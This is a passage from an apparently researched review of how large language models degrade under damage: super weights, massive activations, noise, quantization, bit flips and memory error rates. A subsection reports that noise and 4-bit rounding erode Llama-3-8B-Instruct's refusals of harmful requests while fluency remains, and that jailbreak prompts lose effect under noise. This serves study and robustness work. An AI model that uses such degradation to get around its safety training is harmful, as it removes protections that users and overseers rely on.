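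Apple published an index of the super weights the team found. Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B have one each, Llama-30B has three, OLMo-7B four and Phi-3-mini six. All are in down-projections, and most are in early layers. The paper says they are always in an early layer, but the index lists one of OLMo-7B's in the 25th of its 32 layers. The chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B have their super weights at the same coordinates as the originals.

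The three discoveries also involve the same two positions in Llama2-13B's hidden state. The super weight writes to position 4743, and the 2023 normalization weight acts on position 2100. Zhao and colleagues found these two positions to be the most sensitive, and both hold massive activations. The link at 2100 is less well understood, because the normalization weight acts two layers before the massive activations appear.

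### From one weight to every word

The chain of events starts with the first token of the text, which has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its attention block reduces to one fixed matrix. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that this matrix steers almost any first token in the same direction. In seven Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks often produce them in the same way, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves.

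An early feed-forward block then amplifies that direction. One row of its gate-projection and the matching row of its up-projection point almost the same way, and SiLU barely changes large positive values. The corresponding internal entry is therefore close to the product of two similar numbers, so it grows roughly as the square of the input's component along that direction.

The down-projection multiplies this large entry by the super weight, and the product lands in one position of the hidden state. Subramanian and colleagues found that the super weights they ranked in OLMo-1B are on average 58 times the size of their immediate neighbours in the matrix. Neither the large entry nor the large weight would be enough alone. Many large weights multiply ordinary entries and have no unusual effect, which explains why the other 7,000 could be removed with little damage.

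The massive activation persists because blocks only add to the hidden state. Later blocks typically add amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller at that position, until one or two blocks near the end add a value of about the same size and opposite sign. Deleting Llama-7B's super weight shrank the massive activation by 75%, so other weights must produce the remaining 25%.

Normalization turns the large value into a constant. LLaMA2-7B's two largest massive activations, for example, occur on the same token and have average magnitudes of 2,557 and 1,507. That token's hidden state has 4,096 entries and a length of about 2,970, nearly all of it from those two. After RMSNorm they become about 55 and 33, while an ordinary entry of 0.2 becomes 0.004, so the token's original meaning has practically vanished. The ratio between the two values is also almost fixed. In one of Sun, Chen and colleagues'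 examples, the four massive activations are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, which form two pairs with ratios of 1.69 and 1.68. The two tokens that carry them therefore look nearly the same after normalization.

Attention then concentrates on these tokens. Their keys hardly change from text to text, and in many attention heads the other tokens' queries match those keys better than any others. Softmax attention weights must sum to one, so when no token is useful to a head, the weight goes to a token whose value is a harmless constant. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Sun, Chen and colleagues isolated the sink tokens' contribution to LLaMA2-7B's attention output and found that it was nearly the same at every token.

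*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing the first feed-forward block's contribution to the first token of LLaMA3-8B prevented the massive activation, and that no attention sink then formed at any depth.

Deleting Llama-7B's super weight shifts its predictions toward words and punctuation that are common in any text. Averaged over 500 prompts, the deletion roughly doubled the probability of "the" and raised that of a full stop about fivefold and of a comma about tenfold. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81.4% probability, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

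#### The part that the activation does not explain

Manually restoring the massive activation that the super weight creates recovers only about 42% of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the weight also matters in other ways. The true figure may be lower. The restored model's scores on two of the seven tests, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, match the intact model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error in the table. Recovery on the other five tests is 31%. Perplexity remained above 700.

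Every token passes through the down-projection, so deleting the weight changes the same position in every token's hidden state. Yu and colleagues restored only the one huge value. The smaller changes to the other tokens, summed over a long text, may explain the remaining loss, although nobody seems to have measured them separately. The result is consistent with the averaging experiment on LLaMA2-7B, where the super weight stayed in place and only the massive activations changed.

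### Does every model have one?

Larger models are fragile too. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) examined weights one step earlier in the computation, in the rows of the gate- and up-projections that produce the largest internal entries, and called them massive weights. The top five entries correspond to ten rows, which hold about 41,000 weights in Llama-3-8B, or 0.0005% of the model. Zeroing these rows cut average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests, where random guessing would average 40%, from 73.0% to 39.4% in Llama-3-8B, from 80.1% to 38.9% in the 70-billion-parameter version, and from 81.3% to 38.1% in Llama-3.1-405B.

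They also did the reverse, keeping those ten rows and zeroing everything else in the two matrices. Llama-3-8B still scored 71.0% and Llama-3.1-405B 76.4%, though the 70-billion-parameter model dropped to 59.4%. Most of that layer's essential contribution to the model comes from a few rows.

Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, held up better. Its router sends the first token mainly to one expert in the critical layer, so Oh and colleagues attacked only that expert. Accuracy fell considerably when they zeroed the rows for the top 50 entries, but the model did not collapse. The super experts found in later mixture-of-experts models are consistent with this result.

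#### Models that lose their massive activations and carry on

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the zeroing experiment on 18 models. OLMo-2-7B had no massive activations. Of the other 17 models, six collapsed when theirs were zeroed, three got much worse, and eight barely changed. The table lists most of the 18 models.

| Model | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity, massive activations zeroed |
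|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
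| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Models within the Gemma family responded very differently, with one model's perplexity rising too high to be meaningful and another's hardly changing. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would break. The closest thing to a pattern was that models tended to be fragile if their massive activations appeared suddenly, stayed flat and vanished at the end, but even this had an exception in Gemma-7B. Replacing the massive activations with their averages was harmless in every model tested.

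Such values can also cause problems in an undamaged model. Some of Gemma-3's activations exceed the largest number that float16 can represent, about 65,500, so the model can produce infinities when it runs in that format.

#### The Amazon replication

Subramanian and colleagues, a team at Amazon Web Services, tested the super weights themselves in 2026. Zeroing the weights at the published coordinates broke all five models they tried. In Mistral-7B, a single weight took accuracy on ARC-Easy from 80.3% to 25.6%, which is chance, and perplexity became infinite. Three weights did the same to Llama-3-8B. Phi-3-mini, with six weights gone, scored 34.3% instead of 81.9%. (The two OLMo models are the ones whose perplexity rose several thousandfold in the section on measurement.)

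The super weights in OLMo-1B did not depend on the prompt. Over 1,000 passages of text, the same nine positions in the model's down-projections produced the largest activation spikes every time.

For five more models they had no coordinates, so they zeroed the two largest down-projection weights in each. This had no measurable effect on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-9B, even though the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 1.20, above the 0.83 of OLMo-1B.

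This null result is weak evidence that the five models are safe. Yu and colleagues located super weights by activation spikes, and their control had already shown that large weights in general don't matter. Owen and colleagues list two of the five, Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, among the models that collapse without their massive activations. Gemma-2-9B is a better candidate for a real exception because neither test did it much harm, although the Amazon team used its chat version.

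Llama-3.2-1B may be an intermediate case. Its four critical neurons can compensate for one another, so the model probably depends on massive activations but not on any single weight to produce them.

#### Chance decides where, training decides how much

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, followed the growth of massive activations in models with 51 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The coordinates that carry them depend partly on chance, since three copies of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed shared none of their top three. Within a run, these coordinates are settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000, which fits with chat versions keeping the coordinates of the models they came from.

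Concentration on a few positions takes longer to develop. McClendon and colleagues ranked the activations of the key token by size and measured the largest ratio between neighbours in the ranking. In Pythia-410m, this ratio rose from about 1, where no position stands out, to about 17 by the end of training. Their own 51-million-parameter model had trained for far fewer steps and was still at the early stage. Removing its largest activation reduced the token's overall magnitude by only about 5%. Longer training may therefore make a model more dependent on one or two weights, though they did not test this by deleting weights.

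### Designs that avoid the spikes

Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in each attention head to supply the constant directly. Massive activations never formed, and the model performed as well as the standard one. Owen and colleagues later found that this fix does not work in every architecture, but that it worked in a Llama-style model with a billion parameters when combined with a method that rescales large weights.

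In the most systematic comparison, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens each, changing one design choice at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Design | Perplexity | Largest activation | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| Extra normalization at each block's output | 9.8 | 520 | 44.7% |
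| The same, with input normalization only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 92 | 42.0% |
| Bounded function in place of normalization | 10.0 | 153 | 61.0% |
| Learned gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 186 | 6.4% |
| Standard, without weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 | 33.8% |

The spikes shrink by a factor of 7 to 40 without worsening perplexity, so a capable model does not need them. Attention sinks do not need them either, since three of the designs keep their sinks and lose most of the spike. This is compatible with the LLaMA3-8B experiment, where removing the spike removed the sink, because that model had already learned to form its sinks using the spike. A model trained differently can learn to form them another way.

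In the gated design, a small learned function of the current hidden state multiplies each head's output and can shrink it toward zero, so a head can contribute almost nothing without attending to a harmless token. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports no attention sinks at a larger training scale, in ordinary and mixture-of-experts gated models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens.

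The last row of the table shows that the spike tripled without weight decay, a routine part of training that pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step. McClendon and colleagues found the same effect when they continued a run from near its peak. Typical activations kept growing without weight decay and shrank with it, and the peak size of the massive activation was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay strength.

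It is still unclear whether any of these designs removes the single point of failure. The comparisons measured activations and perplexity in intact models, and a model without massive activations could in principle depend on a few weights for some other reason.

### Why random damage almost always misses

Suppose a model with 7 billion weights has one super weight. Deleting one weight at random has a 1 in 7 billion chance of removing it, and deleting a million has about a 1 in 7,000 chance. Deleting a random 1% of the weights, or 70 million, has a 1% chance. If a model had six super weights and losing any one would break the model, deleting a random 1% of its weights would have a 5.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of removing at least one of the six.

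These chances rise only in proportion to the fraction of weights deleted. An even chance of losing one particular weight requires deleting half the model, which would ruin it anyway. Random damage degrades a model well before that point. In Zhao and colleagues' random controls, altering 3% of LLaMA2-7B's weights raised its perplexity to 8.5 and altering 5% raised it to 12.5, while the chance of altering any given weight was still only 3% and 5%. Super weights therefore hardly affect how much random deletion a typical copy survives, but they cause a small share of runs to fail much earlier than usual.

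Gaussian noise added to every weight changes the super weight by only a small fraction of its value. Noise with σ = 0.005 is only 0.6% of the largest weight in OLMo-1B, which is 0.83. The massive activations of LLaMA2-7B already vary by several percent from text to text, and holding them constant does not hurt performance, so an error of 0.6% should have no noticeable effect.

Noise in the neighbouring weights is a greater threat. The large internal entry multiplies a whole column of the down-projection, and each noisy weight in that column adds an error to a different position of the hidden state. With 2,048 positions, as in OLMo-1B, the combined error has a length of σ√2,048 times the entry, while the signal is 0.83 times the entry. The error is 27% of the signal at σ = 0.005 and equal to it at σ = 0.018. This rough estimate assumes that the super weight is the 0.83 one, but it suggests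 that strong noise could spoil the massive activation while leaving the super weight almost intact.

Even a large change to a super weight can be harmless if the other weights stay fixed. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors between 0 and 3 and found that, in each model size, some factor above 1 slightly improved accuracy. But changing many large weights independently can reduce accuracy. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 top-ranked weights of OLMo-1B and froze the rest, over a third of the updates exceeded 10% of the weight's original value, and accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 60.7% to 25.3%. Training 4,096 randomly chosen down-projection weights instead raised accuracy to 64.2%.

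Rounding rarely destroys a super weight either, because the largest weight in each group sets the step size. The other weights lose precision instead. If a group contains one weight of 0.83 and the rest lie between −0.06 and 0.06, a 4-bit grid has steps of about 0.06, and nearly nine in ten ordinary weights round to roughly zero. In a group of 128, the damage is confined to that group, but a single grid for a whole matrix would round millions of weights to roughly zero. Yu and colleagues therefore clipped the outliers, rounded everything and then restored the super weight at full precision, which made large groups much less harmful. AWQ also protects the super weight, without specifically targeting it, by scaling it up before rounding (twelvefold in Llama-7B).

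A bit flip could shrink the super weight to nearly zero, but only if it hits one of two exponent bits. For a weight of 0.83 in float16, flipping either bit would divide the value by 16 or more. In a model with 7 billion float16 weights, a random flip has a one in 56 billion chance of hitting either of them. Flips of the top exponent bit in ordinary weights are far more common. At a bit error rate of one in a billion, almost every run contains several of them, while the chance of losing the super weight this way is about two in a billion.

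## Is there a level of damage that makes a model worse without visibly breaking it?

Losing a super weight or flipping an exponent bit usually causes an obvious failure. Weaker damage can leave a model that still writes fluent text but gets more answers wrong. The evidence for this intermediate stage is good for noise and rounding. It is harder to interpret for bit flips because average scores combine nearly unaffected copies of the model with ruined ones.

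### Thirteen million faults

Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, injected more than 13 million faults, one per run, into open models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B. Computation faults flipped one or two bits of an activation. Memory faults flipped two bits of one weight, because error correction in data-centre memory repairs single flips. Scores fell by an average of 2.28% relative to the undamaged models. Multiple-choice scores fell by 1.65% and scores for generated answers by 3.2%. The largest loss was 13.09%, for Qwen2.5-7B with memory faults on GSM8K.

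One study sorted the wrong GSM8K answers of Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B into distorted answers, which had repeated or meaningless tokens, and fluent answers that contained a mistake. In one fluent answer, a plus sign in the second step became a minus sign, and the error carried through to the final number. Most wrong answers were fluent, except those Qwen2.5-7B gave under memory faults. Memory faults distorted 13.28% of outputs, while computation faults distorted about 1%.

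The fluent errors are weak evidence of an intermediate stage because the damage may not have caused all of them. Sun and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the reference answer, so the fluent errors may include problems that the intact model also gets wrong. Such ordinary mistakes would explain why fluent errors followed single-bit faults at all sixteen bit positions, including the last fraction bit, which changes a value by less than 1%. But flips of the top exponent bit produced more fluent errors than flips of any other bit, so the damage must have caused some of them.

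Two random flips among sixteen bits hit the top exponent bit 12.5% of the time, close to both the 13.28% of outputs that were distorted and Qwen2.5-7B's 13.09% loss. Qwen's result therefore looks like one run in eight failing completely, with the other seven almost unharmed.

#### Size, experts and written reasoning

Sun and colleagues found no clear effect of size in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. But each run contained only one fault, so the comparison doesn't account for the extra flips a larger model would receive at the same bit error rate.

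A model's size can matter when damage hits the parts that do a particular job. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) studied the attention heads that copy a name from earlier in a prompt. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", these heads raise the score of "Mary". When the researchers switched some of them off, other parts of the model partly compensated. For example, heads that normally lower the score of "Mary" lowered it less.

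One comparison removed heads from six Pythia models, at a point where the loss of those heads alone would have cut the right name's lead over the wrong one by 0.5. The 410-million-parameter model made up all of this loss, but the 12-billion-parameter model's lead still fell by about 0.38. The smallest model also partly compensated for rounding. When ten of its heads were deliberately rounded badly to 4 bits, their contribution to the lead fell by 1.70, but the lead itself fell by only 0.54. A small model's output can thus look nearly normal despite considerable internal damage.

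Sun and colleagues compared a community-made mixture-of-experts model with eight experts to the ordinary Llama-3.2-3B. The mixture-of-experts model lost slightly more performance on multiple-choice tests and less on translation and question answering. The researchers suggest that a faulty expert corrupts part of the prompt and changes which experts later layers select, which is enough to spoil a one-token answer. Longer answers suffer less because many of their later tokens never reach the faulty expert.

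They also corrupted only the routers that choose the experts. This changed the choice of experts in 78.6% of trials, and in 47.4% of those at least one token of the translation changed, but the average translation score fell by only 2.1%. In contrast, Huang and colleagues found that weight faults hurt their mixture-of-experts model less than the ordinary one on multiple-choice tests. The studies used different models and different numbers of flips, so it is still unclear which type of model tolerates faults better.

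In tests by Sun and colleagues, faults did less harm to Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B when the models wrote out their reasoning than when they were told to give only the final number. Computation faults during the reasoning barely changed the final answers, while memory faults lowered performance by about 10%. The models sometimes wrote a wrong token and still reached the right result.

### From faulty logic to gibberish

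Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped random bits in stored weights at error rates from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ and sorted the corrupted answers into four types:

- fluent text with faulty logic
- text that drifts between languages, such as English and Chinese
- answers that stop too early
- meaningless tokens

One study tested three reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, on AIME problems. At the lowest error rates, nearly all the corrupted answers had faulty logic. Language drift and early stopping appeared at intermediate rates, and at high rates most corrupted answers were gibberish.

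The start of this sequence is doubtful. At an error rate of 10⁻¹², a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has 0.13 flipped bits on average, so most copies are undamaged. Faulty logic at that rate must be mostly the mistakes that intact models make on hard competition problems. Language drift and early stopping are harder to explain that way. Huang and colleagues saw similar drift in DeepSeek-7B-chat, which sometimes switched from English to Chinese after a single flip.

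Programming showed a much sharper change. Wen and colleagues tested models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on LiveCodeBench programming problems. At error rates up to 10⁻⁹, most corrupted answers had faulty logic. Above that rate, every corrupted answer was gibberish. An 8-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format has about eight flipped top exponent bits at 10⁻⁹, so a collapse there would be expected from the earlier experiments.

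Wen and colleagues attribute the sharper change to the strict syntax of code. This explains why a slightly wrong program fails its tests, but not why a model starts to write meaningless tokens. They also used different models for the two tasks, so the difference may come from the models rather than the tasks.

The type of failure also depended on where the flips fell. In the attention and feed-forward blocks, answers went from faulty logic to gibberish as the error rate rose from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸. With flips only in the final scoring matrix, the models still produced a mix of language drift and early stopping at 10⁻⁷. The token table was the most tolerant part. Some larger models began to fail at lower error rates than smaller ones, but size alone did not predict tolerance.

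### Which abilities go first

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, provide the best evidence of a gradual decline within a single damaged copy. They applied seven kinds of damage to eight chat models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four kinds were random (Gaussian noise, zeroed weights, deleted neurons and deleted layers), and three were the compression methods Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ. For noise and the other kinds with continuously adjustable strength, they looked for strengths at which a model kept 95%, 85%, and so on down to 8% of its above-chance score. Noise produced every level, so ability does not vanish all at once.

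They describe the decline with one formula:

c = exp(−n·h)

Here c is the share of its above-chance score that a model keeps on a task, h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of the task. On a task that is twice as fragile, the model loses the same share of that score at half the damage strength. The formula explained 87% to 95% of the variation for noise, zeroed weights and deleted neurons.

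Within one model, tasks failed in nearly the same order under different kinds of damage. The median correlation in failure order was 0.90 between two kinds of random damage and 0.875 between random damage and compression. However, the order under GPTQ rounding in one model was almost no help in predicting the order in another.

Fragility depended mainly on the answer margin, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong answer in the intact model. If damage shifts the scores by random amounts whose variance grows in proportion to h, fragility should be proportional to 1/μ², where μ is the task's margin, so halving the margin should quadruple the fragility. The measured exponent was 1.95, close to the predicted 2.

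#### Choosing an answer and writing one

Wang and Bagci asked for each answer in four ways. Writing a bare answer was 1.5 times as fragile as choosing it from a list, writing it in a fixed data format (JSON) was 2.5 times as fragile, and writing it twice, separated by a comma, was 8 times as fragile. By the formula, damage that leaves 90% of the ability to choose an answer leaves 85% of the ability to write a bare one, 77% of the ability to write it in JSON, and only 43% of the ability to write it twice.

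At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors in the written-twice format broke the template, and 79% of those still contained the right answer. A model can therefore score very badly under a strict scoring script while keeping most of its knowledge. Even when the researchers ignored the template and checked only for the right answer, writing the answer was still 1.45 times as fragile as choosing it.

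This casts doubt on the usual reading of Sun and colleagues' averages, that generated answers are about twice as fragile as multiple-choice ones. The averages don't account for the score a model would get by guessing. A model that scores 60% on a four-option test and loses 1.65% of that score drops about one point, which is 2.8% of its margin above chance. On a two-option test with a score of 75%, the same relative loss is 5% of the margin. Wang and Bagci also point out that on the same GSM8K problems, models that wrote out their reasoning tolerated faults better than models that answered directly, so length alone does not make an answer fragile.

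#### Plausible errors

Wang and Bagci found that, in all eight models, knowledge of a country's capital survived more damage when the two names occur together more often in Dolma, a public collection of training text. When a damaged model named the wrong capital, the wrong city was more common than the right one in 62% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, so its errors were fluent, in the requested form and often plausible.

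The models' confidence also fell more slowly than their accuracy. Wang and Bagci looked for signs that could reveal the damage without an answer key, but even the best one explained no more than 38% of the variation in lost ability when they applied it to a new model.

Their claims apply only to short answers. On long tasks (written reasoning, code, instruction following and function calls), only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their rank. Pruning also made multi-step reasoning more fragile than the short-answer results suggest.

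### Why perplexity and multiple-choice scores disagree

Damage can raise a model's perplexity without changing its multiple-choice score. Suppose a damaged model puts 99.9% of its probability on a useless word at every position and divides the remaining 0.1% among the other words in their old proportions. The correct token is now a thousand times less probable, so perplexity rises a thousandfold, but the answer options keep their ranking. This may be roughly what happened in OLMo-7B when it lost its super weights.

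The two measures can also disagree in the other direction, because perplexity averages over all tokens and most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose a damaged model behaves normally except at one token in 200, where the probability of the right token falls from 50% to 0.5%. The average loss rises by ln(100)/200, or 0.023, and perplexity rises by 2.3%. If every 200-token solution contains one such token, nearly every solution will be wrong.

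Real solutions seem to depend on a few tokens. Huang and colleagues took one GSM8K solution by Phi-3.5-mini and injected 100 faults at every fourth step from the 4th to the 64th. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most steps but dropped by up to 10% at two. They suspect such steps hold numbers used in the calculation.

Multiple-choice scores can also hide damage that is about to become serious. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) measured how strongly a model favours the correct option after each layer. This margin jumps at a particular layer rather than building up steadily. Removing layers after the jump can shrink the margin while the model still picks the right option, but removing layers from before the jump makes the model collapse. In Qwen3-4B the jump comes at layer 30, with only about 17% of the model's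 depth after it, and the model tolerated little pruning. Across models, later jumps were associated with lower pruning limits (correlation −0.96).

### Does safety training go first?

*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured perplexity, ability and safety in the same damaged copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last three columns of the table show the share of harmful requests that the model answered, according to HarmBench's classifier, Llama Guard 3, and a check for refusal phrases. The noise levels are on the paper's own scale, since a literal σ of 1 would be about fifty times the size of a typical weight.

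| Damage | Perplexity | Accuracy, 11 tests | Harmful requests answered (HarmBench) | (Llama Guard 3) | (no refusal phrase) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Weight noise, level 1 | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise, level 1.5 | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| Weight noise, level 2 | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
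| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 56.0% | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |

Perplexity is a poor guide to safety here. The copy with noise at level 1.5 and the copy with 4-bit weights and activations have the same perplexity, but the 4-bit copy answered more than twice as many harmful requests, as measured with Llama Guard. Rounding only the weights raised perplexity less than the mildest noise did, yet it reduced safety more on all three measures.

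Whether safety declines before accuracy depends on the kind of damage. Rounding the weights to 4 bits reduced the model's refusals by about 11% but its accuracy by less than 4%. The strongest noise reduced refusals by 7% to 17%, depending on the measure, and accuracy by 12%, so neither clearly declined first. The accuracy losses would be larger if measured from chance level instead of zero. The difference between rounding and noise fits Kaya's finding that rounding, unlike random error, shifts behaviour in a consistent direction.

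More safety training can make a model's refusals more tolerant of noise without making the model more tolerant in general. Liu and colleagues gave the model another 100 steps of safety training and then applied the strongest noise again. The share of harmful requests answered without a refusal phrase fell from 28.3% to 14.7%, while perplexity stayed at about 21.

Peng and colleagues, who found the safety basin in LLaMA2-7B-chat, LLaMA3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct and Vicuna-7B, also measured accuracy on three subjects from MMLU. Unlike safety, which stayed flat at first, accuracy declined gradually from the start as random noise grew. The models still wrote fluent text after they stopped refusing harmful requests, so a user would not notice the damage in ordinary conversation. These results agree with the separate basins that Chen and colleagues found for safety, mathematics and programming.

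The collapse in safety may be less abrupt than it looks. Peng and colleagues took about 20 measurements along each direction, spaced about 5% of the weights' norm apart, so they could have missed a gradual decline between neighbouring points.

Weak noise can also make a model safer against certain attacks. Four of six prompts designed to bypass LLaMA2-7B-chat's refusals worked on the intact model, but fewer worked on some slightly noisy copies. Attackers had tuned these prompts to the model's exact weights, so the noise disrupted the attacks before it disrupted the refusals.

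### A comparison with aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, most often a stroke. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) compared 88 people with aphasia to a damaged model at naming the objects in 175 pictures. The model, LLaVA 1.6, combines an image encoder with a 13-billion-parameter language model. The researchers damaged one of the language model's 40 layers at a time by adding noise proportional to the weights, at strengths of 1.1 to 2.0, in 10% to 100% of the layer's units. If every layer holds a similar share of the weights' energy, this corresponds to a relative error energy of about 0.3% to 10% across the language model.

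The mildest damage lowered the share of correct names by 5 to 10 percentage points, and the strongest left only 10% to 25% correct, with a smooth decline in between. The type of error varied with how evenly the model spread its probability over the vocabulary. On a scale where 1 is perfectly even, the average was 0.27 for correct names, 0.39 when the model named a related object (such as "dog" for a cat) and 0.83 for invented words. Mistakes therefore tend to be plausible under weak damage and nonsensical under strong damage.

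Yang and colleagues then tested whether the same pictures led to the same kinds of response in the patients and the model. For six of the eight response categories, including correct answers, the correlation across pictures was between 0.32 and 0.50. It was near zero for the other two, invented words and real words that sound like the right one, such as "mat" for "cat". They had predicted these two low correlations because the model has no stage that assembles words from sounds.

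The resemblance is limited. Correlations of that size account for only 10% to 25% of the variation between pictures, and some pictures, such as the stethoscope, may be hard for anyone. When the researchers excluded failures to respond, the patients' most common kind of error did not match the model's on any picture. Patients often produced partly correct sounds where the model gave no answer or an invented word. The smooth decline is an average over 50 random draws of noise. Naming a picture also takes only one word, so errors have little chance to build on one another.

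### How wide is the stretch in between?

The table lists the thresholds from the experiments on noise, rounding and bit flips. The tests differ between rows, so the thresholds are only a rough guide.

| Damage | Models | Almost unharmed | Worse but still working | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | σ of about 0.003 | Between the two levels | σ = 0.006 (programming) |
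| Noise proportional to weights | Llama-3-8B | η = 0.03 | η = 0.15, a third of GSM8K accuracy lost | Above 0.15 |
| Rounding with GPTQ | Qwen3-8B | 4 bits, 96% of ability kept | 3 bits, 81% kept | 2 bits, 2% kept |
| Bit flips, 16-bit weights | Llama-3.1-8B | Error rate below 10⁻¹⁰ | About 10⁻¹⁰, on average | 10⁻⁹ |
| Bit flips, 8-bit integers | Models of 0.1 to 13 billion parameters | 3 × 10⁻⁴, in most copies | Not measured | 10⁻² |

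When the test is writing a working program, the range of Gaussian noise that makes a model worse without visibly breaking it spans about a doubling of σ, or a fourfold rise in error energy. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B's accuracy loss grew from 2% to a third as η rose fivefold, which is a 25-fold rise in energy. Going from 4-bit to 2-bit rounding also raises the energy about 25-fold, and 3-bit is the only usable width in between. The range is wider for small models. Qwen3-0.6B had already lost 29% of its ability at 4 bits but still had some left at 2 bits.

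For bit flips in 16-bit weights, the results in the middle column mostly come from a mix of model copies, about half with a flipped top exponent bit and the rest almost unharmed.

Some damaged copies of 8-bit models are worse but not ruined. In Liu and Chen's trials, the worst copy of Llama-3.2-1B had a perplexity of 153, which is poor but hundreds of times lower than the roughly 128,000 it would get by giving every token in its vocabulary an equal chance.

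## How often are weights corrupted in practice, and what catches it?

A 16-bit model with 8 billion weights starts to fail when about one stored bit in ten billion flips. Error-correcting memory normally keeps the rate far lower, because the hardware repairs nearly all flipped bits before any program reads them. Faulty processors are a harder problem because they can return wrong results without warning.

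Corruption can enter at three points, and each has its own main safeguard.

| Where the damage is | How long it lasts | Main safeguard | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stored file | Until someone replaces the file | A checksum | Damage that came before the checksum |
| Weights loaded in memory | Until someone reloads the model | Error-correcting memory | Errors that hit several bits of one word |
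| A calculation | One result, or many if the chip is defective | Repeating or cross-checking the calculation | Defects that appear only with certain data or temperatures |

### How often bits flip in memory

Wen and colleagues chose their test range from bit error rates reported for real hardware. These are 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ for error-corrected memory in data centres and 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ for hardware exposed to radiation, as in aerospace. For a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, a rate of 10⁻¹² means about one copy in eight would have a flipped bit. At 10⁻⁵ there would be 1.28 million flips, about 80,000 of them in top exponent bits, and the model would certainly fail. An 8-bit copy would have 640,000 flips, but most 8-bit models have survived thirty times that rate.

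The original sources don't support using these ranges to estimate the damage to a model in service. The data-centre range goes back to *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, 2009), a study of Google's servers from 2006 to 2008. It found 25,000 to 70,000 errors per megabit per billion hours of operation, or roughly 2 to 7 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per hour. At that rate, the 16 gigabytes that hold an 8-billion-weight model would have three to nine errors an hour. But these are errors that the hardware detected, and it corrected the great majority of them.

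The errors were also spread very unevenly. About two thirds of the machines had no error in a given year. Among the memory modules that had any, the worst fifth produced over 94% of the errors. Schroeder and colleagues concluded that most errors came from physical defects, which corrupt the same bits repeatedly, rather than from stray particles.

The source cited for the radiation range is *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*, for which Sullivan, Saxena and colleagues (2021) fired high-energy neutrons at the memory of a data-centre GPU. The error rate in such a test depends on the strength of the beam, and some of the errors occurred only because the beam had damaged the memory cells.

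*Unprotected Computing* (Bautista-Gomez, Zyulkyarov and colleagues, 2016) gives a better picture of raw errors because it studied a cluster without error correction. It scanned the memory of 923 small computers for a year whenever they were idle. After excluding one broken machine that had produced over 98% of the error reports, and counting repeated reports from one defect as a single error, it found about 55,000 errors in 12,135 terabyte-hours. At this rate, a 16-gigabyte model would have one error every 14 hours on average, although most of the machines had none all year.

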